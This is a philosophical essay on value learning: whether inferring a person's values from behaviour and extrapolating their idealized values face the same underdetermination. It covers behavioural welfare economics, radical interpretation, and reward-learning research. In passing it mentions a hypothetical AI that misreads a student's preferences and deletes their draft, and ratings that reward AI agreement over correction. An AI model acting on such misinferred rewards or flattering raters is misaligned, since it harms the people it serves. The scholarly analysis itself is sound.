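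A complete model of how people choose might not help either. Bernheim describes a model in which every option has two scores, u and s, and people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u is above some threshold. On one interpretation, u measures how good an option is for the person and s measures how noticeable it is, so people choose the most noticeable option that is good enough. On a second, u measures how noticeable an option is and s measures how good it is, so people choose the best option among those they notice. On a third, both scores are preferences, which people struggle to reconcile. All three interpretations predict the same choices but differ on what is good for the chooser.

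This is the problem of decompositions again, and none of the three readings is as strange as the degenerate ones. Bernheim considers using people's reports of how they feel to decide between Norman and Norma. He expects these reports to correlate with both scores, because attractive options tend to be more noticeable. Grüne-Yanoff (2022) argues more generally that economists who want to separate preferences from errors of deliberation need to treat preferences as more than dispositions to choose.

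### The rational agent inside the person

The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term *preference purification* for reconstructing the preferences people would have acted on if nothing had distorted their reasoning. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with them. But psychologists can explain why Joe takes the more prominent item without mentioning such an agent. They need to know how the display directs his attention, but not which way of directing it is correct.

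To test the idea, Infante and colleagues give Joe every improvement that Thaler and Sunstein list and call the result SuperReasoner. He has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control and knows everything that has been published, but otherwise has Joe's feelings. He knows exactly how much the apple would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which matters more, he can follow his inclination to take the more prominent item without making a reasoning error. His choices may then depend on how the shelves are arranged, just as Joe's do. If rationality required a complete ranking, SuperReasoner might have to make up part of his, which would not show that Joe had the same ranking all along.

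Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose a method of purification that a doctor could use to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments and fits them to a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then removes both features, replacing the real planner with an ideal one whose preferences fit expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

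Infante and colleagues ask what this method would correct in the Allais paradox. People first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Many take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million in the second.

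Let the utility of $2.5 million be 1, the utility of receiving nothing be 0, and the utility of $500,000 be u. According to expected utility theory, someone who prefers the certain sum must have u > 0.1 + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.1. Someone who prefers the chance of $2.5 million in the second choice must have 0.1 > 0.11u, so no value of u fits both preferences.

The doctor's method would explain these choices by a distorted view of probability, in which the difference between 99 and 100 per cent seems larger than the difference between 10 and 11. But the experimenters tell participants the probabilities. Although the participants behave as if they had false beliefs, Infante and colleagues see no reason to conclude that they reasoned wrongly. The statistician Leonard Savage made the same pair of choices and later changed the second to fit his own axioms. Infante and colleagues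 don't object to that, but they doubt that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

They would accept the doctor's method if its users didn't claim that it finds people's real preferences. A researcher whose model allows each person one home has to assign a single address to people who have two, but doesn't claim to have discovered where they really live. A doctor could simplify a patient's preferences in the same way, and there would then be no hidden preference for the doctor to get right or wrong.

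### Replies to the critique

Hausman replied that we can attribute a preference to Joe without imagining an inner agent. If Joe deeply regrets eating cake and generally cares about his health and appearance, these evidently matter more to him than sweets do. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that Joe regrets the cake when he stands in front of the mirror and thinks about his waistline. If he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted that too. If we asked Joe which setting shows his true self, his answer would likely depend on where he was at the time.

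*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence that distinguishes procedural from structural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how people reason, while structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purification aims only at attitudes that fit together, it needs no inner agent to do the reasoning. This answers the complaint about psychology. But it doesn't tell us what to do for Joe, because always preferring cake and always preferring the apple are both coherent.

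Bernheim's defence departs further from the traditional picture. He doubts that people carry a complete set of true preferences in their heads. He thinks it more likely that they weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose, with weights that depend on the circumstances. He therefore separates *direct judgements*, about things people want for their own sake, from *indirect judgements*, about the means to those things. Norma's choice of a box is an indirect judgement, and the economist may exclude it because she is wrong about the contents. Her preference for apples over pears is a direct judgement, which the economist may not correct if she knows what both are like. When direct judgements conflict between frames, Bernheim leaves the ranking incomplete.

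Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, concedes that the incomplete ranking does not presuppose an inner agent. He maintains that excluding choices does presuppose one, because the economist has to reconstruct reasoning the person never carried out and the preference that reasoning would have led to. He accepts this in the case of Norma's boxes but objects to it in an experiment on compound interest by Bernheim and two colleagues.

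Researchers asked people to value the same investment under two descriptions. For example, an investor could learn that $100 will become $200 in ten years, or that it will grow by about 7.2 per cent a year, compounded. Somebody who doesn't understand compounding might expect only $172 from the second description and so value the investment less. For such people, the researchers treated the valuation based on the final sum as correct. Sugden objects that a final sum and a rate of return are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. People may also decide how much a future payment is worth waiting for without first working out how large it will be. If so, there may be no separate factual belief for the economist to correct.

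Bernheim's reply, *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), suggests a way to test this. People who know only the interest rate might pay to learn the final sum, while people who know the final sum might pay nothing to learn the rate. This would be good evidence that they care about the final sum and use the rate only to estimate it. We would still have to assume that people know which information is useful to them, but that is easier to defend than assuming that one of the valuations is correct.

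### Correcting errors and forming new ends

Excluding a frame is both an assumption about the planner and an idealization condition, as is choosing which of Fred's situations to trust. When a frame is excluded because the person misunderstood the options, as with Norma's boxes, the same evidence can support both the assumption and the condition, because understanding the options doesn't change what the person wants.

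Johanna Thoma, who also commented on Sugden's book, defends purification on this condition. Sugden quotes her as saying that a person's latent preferences are the ones they would reach through ideal, well-informed reasoning from their current interests, as long as the reasoning doesn't change their fundamental interests. He replies that these interests may themselves depend on the frame.

Extrapolation often goes beyond this condition. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates Steve but Fred's extrapolated self does not. If Fred's hatred involves no misunderstanding, Bernheim's definition gives no reason to exclude the choices he makes out of hatred. His wish to be someone who hates nobody would be one more judgement to consider alongside those choices. In the forest example, neither version of Fred has misunderstood anything, so we cannot exclude either version's choice on that ground. If both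 choices are in the welfare-relevant domain, P* ranks neither keeping nor clearing the forest above the other.

Economists come closest to this problem when they consider people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as young children and people with dementia. Bernheim and Rangel suggest relying instead on the choices of similar people whose decisions are not impaired. This is reasonable for an adult with a brain injury, whose earlier tastes may show whom they resemble. A two-year-old who wants more chocolate has fewer settled tastes to go by. Infante and colleagues also point out that the child's wish is not a mistake, since the chocolate really is pleasant. A parent who says no could appeal to what the child will want as an adult, but that depends partly on how the parent raises the child.

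## Whether there is one underdetermination or two

We can often translate an assumption about someone's mistakes into an idealization condition, but that doesn't show that inferring values and extrapolating them face the same underdetermination. Inference may be underdetermined because a relevant fact is hard to observe, whereas extrapolation may depend on a decision that nobody has made.

### Mistakes and ideal conditions

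The case for a single problem has three premises:

1. To serve a person better than they serve themselves, a helper has to say which of their choices are mistakes.
2. What makes a choice a mistake is that the person would have chosen differently under some ideal condition.
3. Observing the person does not show which condition is the ideal.

If all three are true, anyone who assumes a planner has already chosen an idealization condition, perhaps without noticing. In that case, inferring values and extrapolating them face the same underdetermination.

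The first premise, Christiano's point about error models, is hard to deny. The example of Fred's three boxes supports the third premise, because his complete policy is consistent with trusting him after he has been told nothing, the truth or the slogan. So whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on the second premise.

Many definitions of error have this form. On Bernheim's definition, Norma's choice of the yellow box is a mistake if she would choose differently after looking inside. *Position* applies the same pattern to AI training. People say they want an honest AI, but when they rate its answers they tend to reward agreement over correction. *Position* treats these ratings as the error and what people want on reflection as the standard. Somebody else could treat the ratings as people's real taste and the talk of honesty as a wish to sound respectable. Choosing between these readings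 means choosing both a planner and an idealization condition.

But *Position* also proposes measuring factual accuracy by forecasting scores rather than anyone's approval. A forecast of rain is wrong if the day stays dry, even if the forecaster would defend it under any conditions. So we can identify some mistakes without imagining an improved person. The same could be true of mistakes in pursuing what one values, if there were something to compare the choices with.

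### A machine with readable values

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Clippy, a robot that makes paperclips. Its programmers have written its goal, "maximize paperclips!", into one place in its design, which Carlsmith calls a slot. Clippy's behaviour reveals its values but does not constitute them, because anyone can open the robot and read them.

Suppose that Clippy picks a plan that yields 900 paperclips when another would have yielded 1,000. We can call this a mistake just by comparing the two totals with the goal in the slot, without asking what Clippy would have done if it had known more. Now suppose a wiring fault makes Clippy choose the worst plan in every situation, however much it knows and however long it calculates. Only a repair would make it choose well, yet each of its choices is still a mistake. We could call being repaired the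 ideal condition, but we know what would count as a repair only because we have read the goal in the slot, so the goal explains the ideal rather than the reverse.

Reading the slot does take some interpretation. Imagine a second machine that stores −1 for every paperclip and always picks the plan with the lowest total. It makes paperclips as well as Clippy does. We would say that its designers used an odd sign convention, not that it hates paperclips and keeps failing to avoid them. But if a single Clippy left the factory with its search reversed, we would call that a fault.

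An example from David Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) explains the difference. In a certain model of pocket calculator, a hardware state counts as having a number stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. A defective calculator in that state also has the number in register 17, even though the state no longer has its usual effects there. Similarly, a Clippy with a reversed search still has paperclips as its goal, because of what the slot does in other Clippies. This reading requires a rule about which machines to group together, but it doesn't require imagining any of them improved.

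Clippy therefore shows that the second premise is false as a general claim about error, though it could still be true of people. As Carlsmith notes, a subjectivist has little need for idealization in Clippy's case. We could make Clippy far more intelligent and confirm that its values had not changed by checking that the contents of the slot were the same.

### Finding an answer and making one

The case for two problems starts from a difference between what inference and extrapolation are meant to find. An observer who infers rewards assumes that the person already values something, so the assumed planner is either correct or incorrect, even if nobody can check it. Some extrapolators don't think there is already an answer to find. Carlsmith calls their view *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person "if and only if, and because" the person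 would have certain attitudes towards it, such as wanting or endorsing it, after some idealization procedure.

An idealizing subjectivist holds that music is valuable because people would want it under idealized conditions. This claims more than that value and idealized wants always match. Suppose that music is good whatever anyone thinks of it, and that everyone with full information would notice this. Fully informed people would then want music exactly when it was good, but their wanting it would not make it good. For the subjectivist, the question of what is valuable has no answer until someone specifies the idealization procedure, so there is not yet an answer for the evidence to leave open.

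Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, uses a watch to show which justification for idealizing this view gives up. If you want to know the time, you have a good reason to replace a weak battery, because the time does not depend on your watch and a new battery will help the watch track it more closely. If your watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and you could not justify a new battery in this way. An idealizing subjectivist likewise can't say that full information makes a person's wants a more accurate guide to what is valuable for them, because on this view there is nothing independent of those wants for them to be accurate about.

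Enoch considers other reasons to idealize. One is that idealized wants give more plausible verdicts than actual ones. He replies that we could construct many theories to fit the same verdicts, so a theory needs something more in its favour. Another is that people try to imagine an option vividly when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent values to detect. He concedes that his argument does not work against philosophers who openly propose to revise what we mean by value, and Sobel points out that many of the best-known idealizers do this.

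Enoch argues that subjectivists can't justify idealization by saying that it helps us track an independent fact about what is valuable. An observer who infers values from behaviour can give a reason of this kind. If Fred already values something, a better model of his errors helps the observer identify it more accurately.

Sobel's defence of full information restores some tracking to extrapolation, because what an option would be like is an ordinary fact. Enoch replied in a further paper, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel is right, his reason supports only the conditions that improve a person's picture of the options. It gives little guidance on whose company Fred should keep or whether to remove his hatred of Steve.

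Sobel also describes Donald Hubin's view that when somebody gets what they thought they wanted and is disappointed, the disappointment is a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. On this view, an extrapolator who imagines an informed Fred is trying to find out what the real Fred already wants, just as an observer of his behaviour is. An extrapolator who accepts this view therefore faces underdetermination, as the observer does.

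Carlsmith gives an example in which there seems to be nothing left to detect. An altruist learns that a novel containing no falsehoods or direct errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists, and that it would do the same to the altruist. The altruist knows what they value now and what they would value after reading it, but can still ask whether the novel would open their eyes or brainwash them. They have already predicted their reaction, so predicting it more precisely won't help answer that question.

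Asking the idealized person whether they endorse the procedure that produced them doesn't help much either, because a great many procedures would pass that test. Carlsmith observes that if someone brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, you would probably approve of the process, since it led you to care about them.

The lack of a prior answer also makes it harder to say when to stop extrapolating. Amin and Singh's observer has a true value to estimate and can stop once the estimate is within 1 per cent of it. Carlsmith imagines letting ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, then wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, and says it feels like a game of naming the largest number.

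### People without a slot

So far, the case for two problems has assumed that there is something in people for an observer to find. Carlsmith assumes that people have no separate slot for values, and describes our beliefs, values and habits of thought as a jumbled mess. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, reports a similar difficulty in working out how a machine could model people on their own terms rather than as ideal agents with defects. The models Steiner imagined were too fine-grained to contain any basic object that was "the values". Steiner had not built them, so they are weak evidence about the brain, though nobody has found a slot for values there either.

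Armstrong and Mindermann sometimes write as if people have a reward function independent of any interpreter, and sometimes as if they don't. They say that a person has a reward function, and they refer to the "true decomposition" of a policy. But they explain what makes a decomposition reasonable by appealing to human judgements about rationality, and they cite evidence that these judgements vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a decomposition of a person's policy would carry information about the culture, personality and recent history of whoever made it. This is a source of error to remove if people have a reward function independent of any interpreter, but if they don't, the interpreter's standards may be part of what gives a person a reward function.

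The answer depends on a distinction the philosopher W. V. Quine drew between translation and physics. He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai", which might mean a rabbit or an attached part of a rabbit. Quine argued that, with suitable adjustments elsewhere, the linguist could write two translation manuals that contradict each other but both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. Two theories in physics might also contradict each other but both fit every possible observation. For many years Quine maintained that there is still a fact of the matter in physics, but not in translation.

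*Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) explains why Quine should not be read as saying that a right translation exists but is hidden. If reference were an unobservable natural relation, he could hardly hold at once that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, that we may correctly take Smith's word "rabbit" to refer to cabbages, and that there is no relevant physical or behavioural difference between him and Smith.

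We can apply the same test to decompositions. The choice between two descriptions of Fred is underdetermined if both fit all his behaviour but they differ about something in his brain, such as where he believes the diamond is. If they agree about every physical fact and still assign him opposite wants, Quine would say that neither is the right one. Theorem 1 concerns only behaviour, so we can't tell from it which kind of gap this is. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, an essay on Nick Bostrom's website, argues that indeterminacy of translation is a matter of degree and probably slight. If the same is true of wants, most of the gap comes from missing evidence.

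In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson added beliefs to the linguist's problem. What speakers say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, so the interpreter faces two unknowns, as an observer does in p(R) = π. Davidson's solution, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, was a *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, by the interpreter's own standards, and then solves for the meanings. An observer who assumes a planner and solves for the reward does much the same. Davidson later divided the principle into two assumptions, that speakers are largely right about the world and that they are largely rational.

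*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) includes desires as well. Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how his states depend on one another. He asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how we could find out. Two of his six constraints on a correct interpretation bear most directly on reward inference. Under the *rationalization principle*, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does, which counts heavily against a contrary planner. Under Lewis's version of charity, we should represent Karl as desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis admits that in practice this means what we think Karl ought to desire, and asks whether it would be better to go by an opinion we don't hold.

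Lewis then allows for Karl's circumstances by saying that we should also ascribe to him the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. Interpretation therefore involves a counterfactual too, which gives the one-problem view some support where people have no slot. But the counterfactuals differ, because an extrapolator imagines Fred with better information than he has, whereas Lewis asks us to imagine ourselves with only Karl's information.

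If somebody proved that two conflicting interpretations of Karl satisfied every known constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. But he accepted some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good, and suggested a compulsive thief's confused desires as an example. In his postscripts, he says we could then credit Karl with only the attitudes on which the tied interpretations agree. Bernheim and Rangel are similarly cautious in leaving their ranking incomplete.

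Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, doubt that such constraints are enough. Lewis relied on decision theory, the theory of how beliefs and desires combine to produce choices, and on a theorem that recovers degrees of belief and desire from a person's preferences. In the version Lewis used, preferences determine only the product of probability and utility, much as the driver's trips determined only the product of β and the difference in value. In their example, Karla considers two statements, one that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and the other that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. She may definitely think one is more likely, but her preferences can fail to determine which.

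They find that other versions of the theory avoid this only by placing conditions on an agent's preferences that no real person could meet, or by relying on information that an interpreter could not get from the physical facts. Charity does not solve the problem either, because three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would each arrive at a different charitable reading of Karla.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume there is a fact about what Karla believes, so they conclude that this method of interpretation fails. Somebody who thinks interpreters partly construct a person's attitudes could accept every step of the argument and conclude instead that there is no such fact. Davidson was fairly relaxed about this possibility, and compared choosing between acceptable interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. But switching temperature scales doesn't change whether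 someone should wear a coat, whereas a helper who attributes the reward function R to Fred and one who attributes −R would try to do opposite things for him.

### The gap between is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison with Hume treats behaviour as the *is* and the person's reward function as the *ought*. Taken at face value, the comparison doesn't quite fit. Fred's desire for the diamond is a fact about him, so somebody who infers it from his behaviour moves from one *is* to another, as a doctor does when inferring a disease from its symptoms. With Clippy, one more observation, the contents of the slot, closes the gap that Theorem 1 describes but leaves Hume's gap open, because it doesn't show that anybody ought to make paperclips.

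Lewis's principle of charity suggests a better defence of the comparison. If what Karl wants depends partly on what he ought to want, then inferring his wants from his behaviour requires an *ought*. The inference would also require one if calling a choice a mistake already meant criticizing it. So the comparison with Hume is apt if people's wants depend on interpretation, but misleading if people have slots.

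Idealizing subjectivists face Hume's gap directly. They tend to accept that facts about the world cannot supply a person's ends, and hope that the person's own idealized attitudes can. But the altruist who knows everything about the novel still has to decide whether the egoist's judgement should count. This is a question about which attitudes ought to have authority, and no further fact about the altruist's brain or the novel would obviously settle it.

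### Interpreting first and extrapolating afterwards

A third possibility is that there are two problems and one contains the other. To correct Fred's false beliefs while respecting his wants, an extrapolator has to know which are which. Only a decomposition can separate them, so extrapolation includes the whole problem of reward inference. After solving it, the extrapolator still has to decide how Fred's mind may change and which new ends to accept.

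If we simulated Fred's brain, gave it ten years of lectures and then asked it what it wants, we would only postpone the problem of interpretation. We would not need to separate Fred's beliefs from his wants beforehand, but we would still have to interpret the answer, since the simulated Fred may be saying what he thinks his teachers want to hear.

The answer to the first problem can change how serious the second one is. Suppose Fred says today that he wants to keep the forest. If he cares about the trees, whether he still wants to keep them after hearing the two true accounts could depend on which he hears last. If he cares only about pleasing the island's chief, who likes trees, neither account changes his mind, so their order makes no difference. An extrapolator who knew Fred's motive would know whether to worry about the order.

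Carlsmith asks what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information. We could build a vast, well-informed mind from either one, but it would be strange to treat that mind's wishes as the rock's. The nested view can easily explain why, since a rock has no wants for an extrapolator to start from. But a dog does have wants, and Carlsmith is just as reluctant to let a version of Fido with an enormously enlarged mind decide whether to put the real Fido down. The result's authority therefore depends both on starting from real wants and on how the mind has changed since, which is what the second problem is about.

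The nested view faces a difficulty because it needs the two steps to be separate. If people have no slot, an idealizing subjectivist applies the procedure directly to the jumble, without first finding a utility function to improve, and the result does for the person what the slot does for Clippy. Extrapolation would then be a way of solving the first problem rather than a later step. A defender of the nested view can reply that Lewis's constraints give us at least a rough interpretation of Karl as he is, without idealizing him. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how much its possible roles in a subjectivist theory differ. It could have at least two roles in the nested view, since we might imagine a better-informed Fred to find out what he wants now or to decide what he should come to want.

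### If we understood the brain completely

Suppose neuroscientists could explain every step by which Fred's brain produces his behaviour, and could predict how he would respond to any message, drug or upbringing. The three views differ on what this knowledge would settle.

| View | What the neuroscientists could settle | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| One problem | everything Fred does and would do, but not which of it is a mistake | a single choice of ideal, which would fix both his present and his extrapolated values |
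| Two separate problems | what Fred values now | which changed versions of Fred to trust, with no help from the discovery |
| One problem inside the other | what Fred values now, as far as there is a fact | how his mind may change, but with far fewer starting points |

The one-problem view is most convincing if Fred's brain has no slot that stores his values. Two neuroscientists could then agree about every neuron and still disagree about whether his hatred of Steve is something he wants or a disturbance, and further measurements would not help. If they agreed on an ideal condition under which the hatred disappears, they would settle both what Fred values and what an improved Fred would value.

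But agreeing about the hatred would not settle whether an improved Fred should hear about famine or the forest first. A defender could include the order in the ideal, along with the hours of thought and the company. There would then be one choice of ideal in name, but it would include decisions about many future Freds, and most of those decisions are not needed to judge whether Fred reached for the wrong box today. This is a good reason to think that extrapolation requires something extra, even for people without slots.

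The case for two problems is strongest if the brain contains something that works as a goal. Neuroscientists could then read what the altruist values, but deciding whether to trust the novel would be as hard as before. On the nested view, that decision would be just as hard, but the discovery would still help an extrapolator, who could discard every extrapolation that started from the wrong wants. The nested view seems closer to the truth here, because an extrapolator who mistook Fred's wish to please the chief for a love of trees would go wrong however carefully they chose the other settings. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's argument allows for a less hopeful outcome, in which Fred's beliefs and desires are definite but do not follow from the physical facts, so even a complete neuroscience would not reveal them.

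The right view may also differ from one want to another. A thirsty man's brain may well contain something that works like a slot for water, and neuroscientists could then tell that he wants a drink without imagining an idealized version of him. But a man who has never thought about whether to clear a forest may have no attitude to it until somebody asks him. The question would then help create the attitude, whether an observer records his first answer or an extrapolator records his answer after a week's thought. Both would also choose how long he thinks before answering.

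## What evidence and which assumptions can narrow the choice

Theorem 1 applies to an observer who knows only how a person behaves and assumes nothing about the planner. Researchers in reward learning have tried to get around it by collecting other kinds of evidence and looking for assumptions that are short or widely shared. Someone extrapolating values can try the same remedies, though some work less well for that purpose.

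### Reading the mechanism

Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice can fold, which gives Bob the pot, or call, in which case the better hand wins. She has a full house, and only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob might hold would beat it. Alice calls, although Bob has been playing as if he had that pair.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use this hand to ask what Alice wants. She may want money, trust the odds, and call because she expects to win. Or she may want Bob, trust his confident manner, and call because she expects to lose a large pot to him, which she hopes will flatter him. Both reward functions explain the call, even though they are exact opposites here.

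Suppose Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two versions. The "money" version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent. The "love" version estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 per cent. It seems we could learn Alice's motive by reading her code, though we couldn't infer it from her call alone.

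It does so only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean. Suppose that the number labelled as Alice's chance of winning in the love version is really Bob's chance. Alice then calls when Bob will probably lose, so she wants his money. Changing the label would not change what the program does. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this as the old problem of *symbol grounding*, which is to explain what makes a symbol inside a machine stand for something outside it.

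We could ground this symbol by dealing a thousand hands and checking whether the number is high when Alice wins or when Bob does. We would then know what the program estimates. But we would still have to assume that it uses the estimate sensibly, because an Alice who wanted to lose would run the same program as the money version if her programmer had reversed the inequality sign by mistake. With a brain, we would also have to find the symbols before we could test them, because they aren't labelled.

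This remedy also helps with extrapolating values, because what Alice would want after a year's thought may well depend on whether she starts out wanting money or Bob. A full reading of the brain could also show how a person's wants change. In the forest example, it would reveal the rule for how each account changes what Fred wants, and we could then calculate what he would want after any series of accounts. But that rule does not determine which series he should hear.

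### Short assumptions and shared judgements

Armstrong once argued that excluding every wrong reward function by example would amount to writing out the right one by hand. But a general rule for finding reward functions could be much shorter than the reward functions it finds. For example, a scanner could search an agent's program for two components: one that assigns a number to every possible history, and one that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, it reports the numbers as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it reports zero. The scanner might take a few hundred lines of code and extract a reward function a million lines long.

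The scanner contains a normative assumption, since it treats the numbers an agent consults as what the agent wants. No general method can establish what an arbitrary program does, so a programmer could hide the components from the scanner. It would report zero if run on a human brain. A scanner for people would need many more assumptions about how human minds work, though it might still be far shorter than a full account of anybody's values.

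Some of those assumptions could come from judgements that people already share. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment on *anchoring*, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Hardly anyone would defend letting those digits affect a price. But the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, and people have no intuition about why, or about how much to subtract from a particular person's bid. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging rationality to social skill, which feels simple to us but is very hard to write as an algorithm.

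People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, as the Allais experiments and the comparison of Americans with Indians showed. Shared judgement therefore works best for excluding extreme answers. It can do the same for extrapolation, where nearly everyone would reject a blow to the head and accept telling Fred where the diamond is. However, people have a lifetime of practice noticing each other's mistakes, and they often see what happens when somebody corrects one. Nobody has met a person who has thought for a thousand years, so any agreement about how to treat such a person would rest on much less experience.

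### Learning people's mistakes from data

If nobody can specify people's systematic errors, a machine might be able to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt at this. It describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that treats the student as noisily rational can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that explains the delay by impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

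Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. When the rewards are known, the learner can adjust the network until it reproduces the observed behaviour. Once the network is good enough, the learner can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

They assumed in both versions of the method that a person plans the same way in similar environments. With that assumption alone, the learner could still infer the opposite of the person's values, so each version added another. In one, the learner knows the rewards in some tasks. In the other, the person is close to optimal, and the network learns to imitate an optimal agent before it sees any of the person's behaviour.

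They tested these methods on 12 simulated agents in small mazes. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, for example, and others planned only a few steps ahead. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function:

| What the learner assumes about planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
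| The planner is learned, with rewards known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The planner is learned, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| The planner is learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

When the agent was optimal, the learner without help predicted 72 per cent of the agent's actions in mazes with new walls, compared with 64 per cent for the learner that started from an optimal planner. It had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour well, but the reward function was almost useless without that planner. Theorem 1 would lead us to expect this.

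Learning the planner also lowered performance. With an optimal agent, an exact planner scored 98 per cent, while the network scored about 87 per cent even when it had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Better networks could reduce the loss, but they would still need known rewards or a starting point.

More recent work uses richer models of error. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model drivers who plan as if the only objects on the road were the ones they notice. Using traffic scenes recorded on real roads, the researchers recovered the attention biases of simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, but they had to assume they already knew the drivers' rewards.

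Banerjee and colleagues also tried ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. It explained the skidding by adding a reward for driving on ice, and still reproduced the driver's behaviour badly. The poor fit could reveal that the assumed planner was wrong only because they allowed just a few kinds of added reward. With no such limit, some reward function always fits. For noisy choosers, Rawat and Rust construct one by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. A noisily rational agent with those rewards would behave exactly as the person does.

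### A language model as the judge of bias

Developers train language models partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People choose between two answers, a reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and the developers train the language model to earn high scores. The usual method assumes the same β for every choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lets β vary with how biased each choice appears to be.

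One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read that Linda studied philosophy and took part in protests, and most of them then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the new method, a second language model looks at each choice and estimates the probability D that it reflects a bias of this kind. The method then sets

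β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. Take k = 10 and θ = 0.5 for illustration. A choice with D = 0.9 gets a β of about 0.02, while a choice with D = 0.1 gets about 0.98. When training starts, each choice pulls on the reward model in proportion to its β, so one sound choice outweighs three suspicious ones.

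Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that psychologists and computer scientists had written to provoke known biases. They simulated human feedback in which three out of four choices were biased. On the larger set of questions, a model trained with the usual fixed β answered correctly less than 2 per cent of the time. With the adjusted β, it answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for the same model before this training.

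The improvement depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognized more than 85 per cent of the time, correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed β. For the four biases where it did little better than chance, they rose by at most one point. The judge tended to misidentify which answer was biased for some biases, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to decide whether to reverse the judge's scores for that bias. These examples provided the kind of information that behaviour could not provide in the choice between R and −R.

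Horter and colleagues acknowledge "the risk of paternalism" in letting a language model overrule what people have explicitly said. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good reply for the Linda problem, where the rules of probability show that the common answer is wrong. It is weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, which they also tested. Someone who sits through a dull play because the ticket was expensive may be making a mistake, or may care about finishing what they start. Experiments can show that the ticket's price affects who stays, but we need a further assumption to say that it should not.

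The method already involves a small extrapolation, since it aims to learn what people would prefer without the bias. A more ambitious extrapolator might train a similar judge to tell which changes of mind are improvements. The judge would need some labelled examples. These are easy to find when someone learns that a box is empty or corrects a sum, but we have no correct labels for the two Freds who heard about famine and the forest in different orders.

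Starting from an optimal planner also has a rough counterpart in extrapolation, which is to start from Fred's present values and change them only when we have a reason to. In the mazes, behaviour in thousands of tasks moved the network away from its starting point. Fred's present behaviour can show that he is misinformed, but it would not move his values towards those he would have after a thousand years, so under this rule most of them would stay the same.

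### The person's own standards

If outsiders shouldn't impose a standard, we could use Fred's own, as Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" suggests. But Fred today may not understand the options, and before we could ask an improved Fred, we would have to choose the conditions that produce him.

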